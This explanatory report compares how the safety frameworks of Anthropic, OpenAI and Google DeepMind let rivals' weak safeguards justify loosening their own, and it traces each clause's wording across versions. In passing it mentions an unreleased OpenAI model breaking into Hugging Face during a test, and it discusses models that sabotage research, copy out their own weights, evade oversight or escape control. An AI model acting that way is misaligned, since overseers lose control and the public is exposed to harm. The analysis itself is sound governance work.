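# Competitor-contingency clauses in the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic safety frameworks

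## What are the three safety frameworks, and why would they mention rivals?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company publicly states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and which protections it must have in place if a model has them. These are abilities that could cause very large harm, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. Three of the leading developers have such a policy. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies wrote these documents themselves, beginning in 2023, and can rewrite them.

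At one time or another, all three companies have also included a competitor-contingency clause, a passage that ties their own safeguards to what other developers do. The wording has differed between companies and between years, sometimes by a lot. The clauses have reflected much the same worry, that a company that holds back alone may lose ground to less careful rivals without making the world much safer.

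### From test to safeguard

OpenAI went through the whole procedure in the summer of 2026 with Astra, an unreleased model. In August it found preliminary evidence, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack ability. Critical is the higher of the Preparedness Framework's two capability thresholds (the lower is High), which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company owes stronger safeguards. While it gathered more evidence, OpenAI paused work on Astra and also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for about two weeks, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access,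 Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. That finding obliged OpenAI to add stronger safeguards, and it has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Under the other two frameworks, the developer also tests the model, compares the result with a threshold, adds the safeguards required at that threshold, and holds back if they are missing. The safeguards depend on the threat. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic commits to run filters that are hard to trick, control which trusted users may bypass them, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and maintain its security controls.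 According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Deciding whether a model has met a threshold takes a good deal of judgment. Another of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress that the company would expect without such help. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold, basing this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other about a trend.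 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had meanwhile calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's confidential August figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the company had not yet met the threshold in July.

The company is also the first to judge its own compliance. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several shortfalls, including a round of tests that ended three days after the three-month deadline and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not have to rush. That may well have been sensible, but it means a company can respond to missing a rule by loosening it.

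### Baseline, marginal and absolute risk

Suppose that two shops in a town sell fireworks and that both check their customers' ages. The hospital treats ten children a year for burns. Then one shop stops checking, and the number rises to 100. The owner of the other shop works out that if she stopped checking too, it would rise only to 103, because nearly every child who wants fireworks can already buy them across the road. (The numbers are invented.)

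For the second owner, the 100 injuries are the baseline, the 3 she would add are the margin, and the total of 103 is the absolute figure. With AI, baseline risk is the risk of severe harm already posed by other developers' models. Marginal risk is what one company's model adds to that, and absolute risk is the sum of the two.

What a company may do can depend on whether it measures marginal or total harm. The second owner can stop checking ages if she has promised to keep her marginal harm small, since she adds three injuries to 100, but not if she has promised to keep selling only while the town's total stays low. Once she stops, the first owner would prevent about three injuries by checking again on his own, and he would lose the customers. Each owner can then justify not checking by pointing to the other, so the town stays at 103 injuries, although it could return to ten if both checked.

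The fireworks example fits misuse best. If one model refuses to help someone with a weapon, that person can try another, so a safeguard on only one of them may prevent little. The example fits less well where the danger comes from the model's own conduct, such as an AI system sabotaging the research of the company that runs it. A careless rival with a similar problem adds to the total risk, so a company would be wrong to discount its own risk by pointing to its rival's.

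### The cost of holding back alone

Safeguards take money and time, and a rival that skips them saves both. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then began to monitor its most capable systems much more closely. The new monitoring examines every token, the small chunks of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, it adds about 20 percent to the computing the work requires. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all models at or above a certain level of ability. A competitor without such monitoring could use that extra computing power to build a better model.

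The argument for a competitor-contingency clause is that a developer that pauses alone would bear costs like these while less careful rivals benefited. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Economists would call this a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all held back, but a developer that holds back alone makes the sacrifice for little benefit. In the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

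The case for these clauses depends largely on the idea that a careful company does more good by staying at the front than harm by adding to the race. The companies that make this argument would profit if it were right, so it is worth examining closely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that a leading company can pull others toward good practice with more force, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

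The same essay contains one of the better reasons to think that holding back alone may make a meaningful difference, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. If he is right, one shop that keeps checking ages does more than prevent three injuries, because it also makes it harder for the other shop to go on as before. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. He also grants that commercial competition toward lower standards is "very real."

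On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). How its rivals respond should give some evidence of which account is closer to the truth.

### The 2023 proposal

The idea that a safety policy should allow for rivals dates from the first such policies, in 2023. That year METR, then named ARC Evals, advised several developers on what it called responsible scaling policies, where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. Anthropic's first policy took effect on September 19. In its announcement, Anthropic credited METR with originating the approach. METR set out its own thinking on September 26 in a public post, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023).

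The proposal was for a policy that people could support whether they feared AI greatly or thought it too early to worry. Developers would continue while tests found no dangerous abilities, and stop if tests found abilities that their protections could not handle. Under the proposal, a good policy would name the abilities that make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, and the tests that give early warning. It would also commit the developer to pause if its protections were inadequate, and let outsiders check that it had complied.

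They meant the pause to be specific, and gave the example of a model that could help make bioweapons. If the developer could not stop users from getting that help, it would have to withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff. If the problem was that someone could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it), the developer would have to protect them as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough. For more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, they suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

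They then asked what would happen if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not. They wrote that such policies might then fail to reduce risk or even increase it, and proposed allowing some flexibility under certain conditions. The developer must believe that the risk from other actors' continued scaling is unacceptably high, and it must have exhausted the other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. In some scenarios it may then go on scaling while it keeps working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, including itself.

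METR also wanted a developer invoking the clause to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was doing so and that its scaling was "no longer safe," and to be clear that AI systems, including its own, posed immediate catastrophic risks. The developer would still have to test rigorously. METR expected developers to put more work into protections to avoid ever having to make such an admission.

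This demanding standard is a useful yardstick for the clauses that the companies later adopted. The trigger is danger from rivals' models, so losing customers or falling behind would not be enough alone. But the post does not define the "scenarios" in which a developer may proceed, and it names nobody besides the developer to check the developer's beliefs about its rivals. The three audiences for the admission do not include the general public. The post also does not explain how the flexibility fits with the indefinite pause it suggests for the most extreme abilities, so a developer facing both an extinction-level model and a reckless rival could find support in it for either stopping or continuing.

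The post described voluntary policies as a first step that would probably not be enough. It was revised in October 2023 to make this clearer, after readers objected that it could make such policies look like a good replacement for law.

### Versions and dates

The companies have revised their frameworks often, Anthropic most of all. The dates for Anthropic are those on which each version took effect.

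| Year | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | September 19 (version 1.0) | December | – |
| 2024 | October 15 (2.0) | – | May |
| 2025 | March 31 (2.1), May 14 (2.2) | April | February, September |
| 2026 | February 24 (3.0), April 2 (3.1), April 29 (3.2), May 26 (3.3), July 8 (3.4) | May 28 (a separate Frontier Governance Framework) | April |

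These revisions vary widely in size. Anthropic describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite, but in version 2.2 it amended only one footnote, about which insiders its security must guard against. In version 3.4 it changed how it defines the threshold for automated research and reduced the number of employees who must receive the full text of its Risk Reports, which periodically assess the danger of its models. Zinner was still working from version 3.4 on November 12.

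OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how its practices line up with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) stated at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, and has a section on how OpenAI decides whether a risk is acceptable.

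OpenAI's main framework, the Preparedness Framework, may change soon. On August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because the existing text no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify Astra, and the *Safety* posts listed on its website include no new version between October 7 and November 9.

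## What did Anthropic's policy say about rivals from 2023 to 2025?

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its rules to help stop a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, from causing a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it changed the condition, saying it might loosen them if another developer had weak protections and Anthropic's own models would add little to the danger. That wording stayed in force until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

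### The promise to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, including Anthropic's Claude 2. ASL-3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level brought stricter rules for storing a model and for letting anyone use it.

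To keep its promise to pause if its protections fell behind, Anthropic would test models at set intervals during training. If a test showed warning signs and the storage protections for the next level were not ready, it would stop training and assess how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

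Anthropic measured danger against a baseline, and it accepted that a model might later drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But a footnote in the same document excluded information that people could get from other companies' language models, because counting it could start a "race to the bottom." Another company's model might pose a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, but that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to."

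### The emergency exception

Anthropic put its exception under the rule for updating the policy. It expected most updates to be small, such as adding a safety level, but in an "extreme emergency" it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions." Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI itself had to be helpful in the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governmental authorities, and would make the case in public "to the extent possible."

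This is close to a wartime argument, in which someone is about to cause a disaster, a more capable AI would help to stop them, and the ordinary rules get in the way. It could justify Anthropic taking even a large risk if the alternative were worse. It would be hard to apply it to an American competitor with sloppy filters, although Anthropic offered the rogue state only as an example and never defined an emergency.

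This exception was narrower in some ways than the one METR proposed a week later, since it required a malicious actor and an AI that could help with defence. But it was looser in that Anthropic did not commit to first exhausting other ways of preventing the risk or to telling its employees that its scaling was no longer safe.

### The 2024 footnote

Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024. In it, Anthropic used "ASL" for sets of safeguards instead of models, and listed the Capability Thresholds separately from the Required Safeguards for each. Anthropic also replaced the emergency exception with footnote 18, attached to the rule on changing the policy.

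The footnote covers a scenario in which another developer passes a Capability Threshold, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without "measures equivalent to the Required Safeguards," and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly in making a case to the ..." for regulation that would reduce the risk to acceptable levels.

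The trigger is fairly demanding in that the rival must pose a serious risk for the world, but it is otherwise broad. The rival can be any "actor in the frontier AI ecosystem," whatever its intentions, and it need not have released the dangerous model or even finished building it. Anthropic also didn't limit the weaker safeguards to the threshold that the rival had passed. Taken literally, the clause could let Anthropic respond to a rival's unprotected bioweapons-capable model by weakening safeguards on a model of its own that was dangerous for some other reason, such as its ability to automate AI research. Anthropic probably didn't intend this, since its claim to be adding little risk would then make no sense.

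Anthropic set no standard for confirming that a rival had crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, and the footnote required no report, evidence or outside opinion. For Anthropic's own models, version 2.0 required staff to gather test results and other evidence in a written report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) would use to make a decision. Staff had to test models with their safety training removed, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Anthropic could not test a rival's models this way without the rival's cooperation, and companies do not publish the details of how they protect their weights from theft. A judgment about a rival could therefore involve a lot of guesswork.

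Anthropic promised an acknowledgment but didn't specify its form, timing or audience. The Required Safeguards were part of the policy, so Anthropic would presumably have had to amend it to lower them, and it had promised to publish any amended version before it took effect. Outsiders would then have seen the weaker rule in time to object. They might not have learned which rival had prompted it, or how Anthropic knew what that rival was doing.

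Under the same rule, lowering protections against a catastrophe needed the same approval as any other change to the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would propose it, and the board of directors would approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up. The Trust had no veto. Anthropic had just made Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to its October announcement, also posted on LessWrong as *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

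Anthropic did not say how far it might lower the safeguards, or name a level of total risk at which it would stop regardless of what rivals did. It also gave its small share of the added risk as a reason for lowering safeguards, rather than a condition to check each time. Elsewhere in version 2.0, the Required Safeguards were meant to reduce risk from a model "to acceptable levels," but in the footnote Anthropic left that to US government regulation.

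### From emergency to competition

Suppose that in early 2025 a respectable company had released a model that could walk an amateur through making a pathogen, with no working filters and with weights that anyone could download. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had little basis for relaxing its safeguards, because the company was careless rather than anything like a rogue state, and building a less guarded Claude would not have stopped it. The "race to the bottom" footnote would also have barred Anthropic from counting the other model as part of the background risk. Under version 2.0, the same release would have met the trigger if it posed a serious risk for the world, and Anthropic could have considered lowering its own safeguards.

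The justification for taking more risk had changed along with the trigger. In 2023 it was the benefit of a stronger defence, and in 2024 it was that the additional harm would be small. The later argument is narrower in that it doesn't support taking a large risk to beat a reckless rival, but it is likely to apply more often, because careless developers have been much more common than imminent global catastrophes.

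The 2024 footnote also changed the government's role. Under the 2023 exception, Anthropic would have consulted officials before acting, which gave them a chance to object but no power to stop it. Under the footnote, Anthropic had to lobby the government but could start after lowering its safeguards. METR had wanted the lobbying to come first. Elsewhere in version 2.0, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, but not when it weakened that protection.

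Anthropic left rivals out when deciding whether a model had reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would compare what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A careless competitor's 2025 model therefore could not affect whether Claude reached the threshold, only what Anthropic had to do once it did.

To meet the ASL-3 standard for releasing a model, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards made attackers very unlikely to consistently get information that greatly helped them to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools." Anthropic did not specify whether those tools included a rival's unguarded model. If they did, a rival's release of such a model could have made the standard easier to meet without Anthropic invoking the footnote or acknowledging anything. The equivalent test in version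 1.0 had no such comparison.

### What Anthropic told readers about the change

The footnote was public from the day version 2.0 took effect, but the changelog that Anthropic appended did not mention it. The changelog described eleven changes that Anthropic considered the most notable, down to a longer interval between tests and fewer details about how to run them. It also left out the removal of the emergency exception. Its last entry covered the "procedural commitments," the part of version 1.0 that had contained the exception, but listed only additions, such as more duties for the Responsible Scaling Officer and more input from outside experts. In version 2.0 itself, Anthropic committed to recording any differences from the previous draft in a changelog.

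Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) said the company was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. The policy's main text did keep that commitment, but the footnote allowed Anthropic to change what counted as adequate. METR had asked in 2023 how developers would avoid changing such policies "in a rushed or opaque way." Anthropic published the full text, including the clause, but its summaries gave readers no reason to look for it.

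Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025 and kept the footnote word for word, renumbered as 17. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states, and split its threshold for automated AI research into two. The footnote applied to any Capability Threshold, so it now covered the new weapons threshold too. The only change Anthropic recorded in version 2.2 was the one about insiders and security. The changelogs for these versions don't mention rivals either.

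### Reactions

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares the safety commitments of AI companies, set the old and new passages side by side in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, posted in October 2024. He thought the idea behind the footnote was "fine" but wanted three changes. The first was to distinguish a company that stays behind the frontier from one that is trying to win the race, since a company that stays behind may indeed add little risk. The second concerned a company trying to win because its rivals are worse. He argued that such a company should not base its decision on how much risk it adds, and should accept adding substantial risk if doing so lowers the total risk.

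Stein-Perlman's third change would have made the acknowledgment more specific. He wanted Anthropic to plan to sound the alarm, for example by stating how many deaths per year it expected to cause. He wrote that the figures should sound "totally unacceptable" and be justified only because inaction would be more dangerous. The footnote required less, since Anthropic could have satisfied it with a sentence about the risks of AI in general. A company that had to publish its own expected death toll would probably think harder before lowering its safeguards.

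Other critics focused on the rest of the policy. A comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted a member of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, who complained that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds with vague descriptions. He feared that the extra leeway would lead Anthropic to put scaling ahead of safety as competition intensified. Stein-Perlman agreed that the new version was vaguer but doubted that the old one had been as precise as the SaferAI member implied.

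The vagueness also makes the footnote harder to apply. In 2023, one part of the ASL-3 threshold was a score of 50 percent on tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. An outsider could in principle have run similar tasks on a rival's public model. By 2024, the nearest equivalent was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic would know what that work involved, but it would struggle to show that a rival's model could do it.

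Anthropic employees replied in the same discussion, mostly about testing and terminology. The exchange most relevant to rivals was about auditors. Stein-Perlman had called for strong third-party auditing, and one employee answered that no outside organisation could do it yet, so an audit was "a fabricated option." A METR staff member disagreed, writing that METR had limited capacity but that the bigger obstacle was how much access and information the companies were willing to share. An auditor with access to several developers would have been the obvious choice to confirm that a rival had crossed a threshold without protections, but no such auditor existed in 2024.

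The clause seems to have had little effect on how people understood the policy. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite, one reader recalled that Anthropic employees had almost always described the policy in conversation as an explicit commitment and had invited the reader to hold the company to it. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but the official announcements gave much the same impression. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people believing them. On the wording alone, Anthropic has a partial defence, because it had warned since 2023 that it might loosen its rules in response to other developers. However, the warning appeared under the rule for amending the policy, and from 2024 only in a footnote.

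## How does Google DeepMind's framework take rivals' safeguards into account?

In 2024 Google DeepMind's policy had no clause about rivals. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the policy might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that condition in September 2025 and has since counted the safeguards on other companies' models when judging whether the risk from its own models is acceptable. No version has required it to confirm what a rival is doing or to tell the public that a rival influenced its decision.

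### The 2024 version

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on May 17, 2024, set seven capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), for AI systems acting on their own, biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. If a model came close to a threshold before the right safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, so that no model crossed a threshold without those safeguards.

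The first version of Google DeepMind's framework did not take rivals' safeguards into account. Google DeepMind knew of the argument for flexibility, since the framework cited METR's 2023 post on responsible scaling policies and thanked METR for its help, but it did not adopt METR's idea of an exception for cases where careless competitors continue development. The framework also contained few firm commitments that would need an exception. It described several levels of security and of protection against misuse without deciding which level each threshold required, and Google DeepMind aimed to implement it only by early 2025.

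### "May depend on"

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on February 4, 2025, included the company's first competitor-contingency clause in its introduction. Google DeepMind called the safety of frontier AI a "global public good" and argued that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless every developer applies them. It asked readers to see those safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively." It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols."

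The argument for the condition concerned only "certain mitigations," and it is fairly convincing for some of them, such as protecting a model's weights when thieves could steal an equally capable model elsewhere. But the condition covered all the protocols in the framework, including testing Google's own models for dangerous abilities and having senior staff review the response. A company learns something useful from testing its models even if no other company tests its own.

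The trigger was also much broader than the one in Anthropic's footnote, which was in force at the same time and applied only if a rival posed a serious risk to the world. Google DeepMind's required only that other organisations had not adopted similar protocols. The company did not say which organisations counted or how many had to fall short, and a developer with no dangerous model might have qualified. Unlike Anthropic, it did not promise to lobby for regulation or acknowledge the risk.

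In the same version, Google DeepMind softened its language about pausing. If it lacks adequate safeguards for a model, its response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold." The 2024 wording had committed the company to either a pause or an alternative.

### When weaker security is enough

In version 2.0 Google DeepMind also matched its thresholds to security levels for the first time. It took the levels from RAND, an American research organisation, which grades the protection of model weights by how capable a thief the protection should stop. Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could significantly help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially sped up AI progress, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

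The company might adjust these levels if its "empirical understanding of the risks" changed. Its example was a model not meaningfully different from other widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks." If people have used a similar model for a year and nothing terrible has happened, the ability may be less dangerous than it seemed. This is a sensible way to learn, although a year without disaster is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, and an attacker might need more than a year to build a weapon.

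In September 2025 Google DeepMind kept the passage but replaced the example and deleted the word "empirical." A model might now need less security if it is not meaningfully different from publicly available models "that have weaker security applied," because "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited." The new example doesn't require those models to be harmless. If a rival's poorly guarded model had already helped someone attack a power grid, the September example would apply to a similar Google model, while the February one would not have.

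In every version since, Google DeepMind has kept its level 4 recommendation for fully automated research and repeated that the frontier AI field must adopt it "as a whole." It warns that anyone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could quickly build much stronger systems, possibly with catastrophic results. The company therefore puts the most stress on collective action at the threshold where it most fears theft. It does not say whether it would protect a model at level 4 if nobody else did.

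### From a condition to a factor

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on September 22, 2025. The company removed the "may depend" sentence and stopped describing its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, though it still wrote that they would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It did not draw attention to the removal. The company's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), described a new threshold for harmful manipulation and changes to how the company handles misaligned AI, but did not mention rivals.

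A new summary of the criteria for accepting risk again takes rivals into account. When a model has crossed a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind judges whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough by considering several factors, including how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted that kind of misuse, and "what capabilities and mitigations are available on other publicly available models." The company reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, the risk added by its own release is "likely low." OpenAI lists a similar factor in its framework.

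Staff would build safeguards for the model, test them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. This argument can include the comparison with rivals. An internal governance body then reviews the safety case before any external release.

Google DeepMind gives the example twice, in slightly different forms. In the summary, the other models need only be similarly capable and have few safeguards. In the longer account of the process, the other model must come from another company, have reached the same threshold, and have less effective safeguards than Google's model. A company following the longer version would still have better safeguards than the rival it cited. But both versions are only examples, so neither commits Google DeepMind to keeping its safeguards better than its rivals'.

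The new arrangement is narrower than the old one because a rival's weak safeguards no longer give the company a stated reason to set aside its testing or reviews. It is also easier to use, because Google DeepMind can consider a rival's weak safeguards in its ordinary assessment of each new model without amending its framework, whereas Anthropic would presumably have had to amend its policy.

However, rivals cannot affect whether a Google model reaches a misuse threshold. Since version 3.0, the company has measured how much more a model helps attackers than they would be helped in a world without generative AI. Before that, one of its cyberattack thresholds compared models with the AI tools of 2024. Google DeepMind must still recognise that its own model is dangerous even if other companies have released many dangerous models, and only then may it consider how much difference its safeguards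 make.

Whether the added risk is "likely low" depends a good deal on how attackers behave. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that an attacker may not know that a less guarded model exists, or may find it hard to switch to one, particularly from a hosted service to an open model. They also think a second unguarded model would probably add some risk, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either could alone.

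### Misuse and automated research

For models that can speed up or automate AI research, Google DeepMind does not consider other companies' safeguards when it assesses how safe a deployment is. It considers how well its own safeguards work, how inclined the model is to misbehave, and how severe related events have been. In a footnote, it explains that the two sets of safeguards differ because the kinds of deployment that could cause severe harm differ.

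The explanation is brief, but the distinction makes sense, since sabotage by Google's own model would be just as harmful if a rival were careless. Google DeepMind worries that a model able to speed up AI research might also be better able to undermine human control, and that companies might be tempted to deploy it in riskier ways because it is useful.

A second careless company could add about as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, where releasing another like it could double the chance of an escape. Escaped models might also strengthen one another, for instance by exchanging code. Williams and colleagues consider the risks of losing control of a model the least suited to comparison with competitors.

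For security, by contrast, Google DeepMind allows the comparison for both misuse and automated research. If a model's weights lack the recommended protection, the company may still judge their security adequate, for example if it matches or exceeds the security of "other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles." The company says it treats the two alike because protection against theft generally helps with both kinds of risk. A thief would presumably prefer the least protected of several similar models, whether to make a weapon or build a stronger AI.

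That reasoning covers only human thieves. Google DeepMind notes that security also guards against a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems. A rival's weak security does not reduce that risk, which depends on how well Google guards its own model. Yet the comparison with similar models applies to automated research with no exception for this case.

The framework also assumes that no other group will put significantly more effort into automated research than Google DeepMind does, so the company may judge how close it is to the threshold partly from its own progress. In testing for misuse, by contrast, it allows for outsiders who may work much harder than its own staff to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

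### The April 2026 wording

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on April 17 and was still the newest edition on September 23, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). The company kept both the rival factor for misuse and the security comparison but changed some of the wording around them.

| Passage | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
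|---|---|---|
| Words introducing the criteria for accepting risk | "if, for example" | "if" |
| What misuse safeguards must achieve | "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk" | "an acceptable level" of remaining risk |
| When the added risk is "likely low" | similar models have few safeguards | the same |
| When security may be adequate | it matches or exceeds that of similar models | the same, "based on mitigations already in place" |
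| Recommended security for misuse thresholds | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Stopping the deployment of models whose risk is unacceptable | "reliably prevent" | "prevent" |

The most important change is probably the deletion of "for example" before the criteria. Under version 3.0, Google DeepMind would accept the risk from a model past a threshold if, "for example," its safeguards and security met the tests in the summary, so it could have accepted the risk on other, unwritten grounds. On a plain reading, version 3.1 requires the model to pass the listed tests.

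The tests remain flexible, though. Google DeepMind still judges misuse safeguards on "considerations such as" those it names, and it can still pass a model's security if it "otherwise" finds the protection adequate. Matching similar models is only one example of adequate protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks from before this revision, criticizes "vague commitments that make it difficult to predict company decisions." Removing "for example" in one place helps a little, but an outsider still could not tell from the text how much weight a rival's weak safeguards would carry.

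The raised security recommendation, level 2+, adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access. If other companies protect similar models at about level 2, Google DeepMind could match them and judge its security adequate while falling short of its own recommendation. Under version 3.0, the same security would have met the recommendation.

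Google DeepMind also extended the comparisons to its new Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the safeguards on other public models count there just as they do at the higher threshold. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out that they could significantly undermine human control. For those models the company recommends no particular security level. It requires only adequate security, and matching similar models is one of the few yardsticks it offers. This is an odd place to rely on what other companies do, because a model that is good at evading oversight is the one most likely to try to copy itself to outside systems.

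Another addition to version 3.1 could let Google DeepMind take rivals' safeguards into account less directly. Google DeepMind now writes that it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose the specific safeguards, "informed by the threat landscape at that time." It does not mention competitors in that passage, but the threat landscape would be different if attackers already had a dangerous model without safeguards.

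### Confirmation, approval and disclosure

Google DeepMind does not have to confirm that a rival's model is similarly capable, or that its safeguards are weak, before taking the model into account. It sets no standard of evidence for these judgments and does not ask an outsider to check them. It also makes no commitment to strengthen its own safeguards again if the rival improves its safeguards, although it may update them in light of what it learns after release.

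This matters because the likely mistakes would all make a rival's model seem more dangerous than it is. Williams and colleagues note that companies may exaggerate what their models can do, and that some of their safeguards are invisible from outside because the company keeps them secret or because they do not show in the model's behaviour. An assessor who believed the exaggerations and missed the hidden safeguards would underestimate how much risk their own model adds. Commercial pressure could reinforce the error.

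Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who approves the company's response when a model nears a threshold. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might do so, including the AGI Safety Council, which would also review the framework's implementation. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 refer instead to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls it thin because it does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who would decide whether a rival's weak safeguards justified weaker ones at Google.

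The framework also does not require Google DeepMind to tell the public. Since version 2.0, Google DeepMind has said that it aims to share information with government authorities if a model past a threshold "poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety," where doing so would help make AI safer. The information may include its plans for safeguards. Google DeepMind may also consider telling other organisations.

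Even this modest aim might not apply when a rival had influenced the decision. If Google DeepMind concluded that its model added little risk because a similar one was already available, it could also conclude that the model posed no material risk to the public and that there was nothing to report.

### Criticism without a reply

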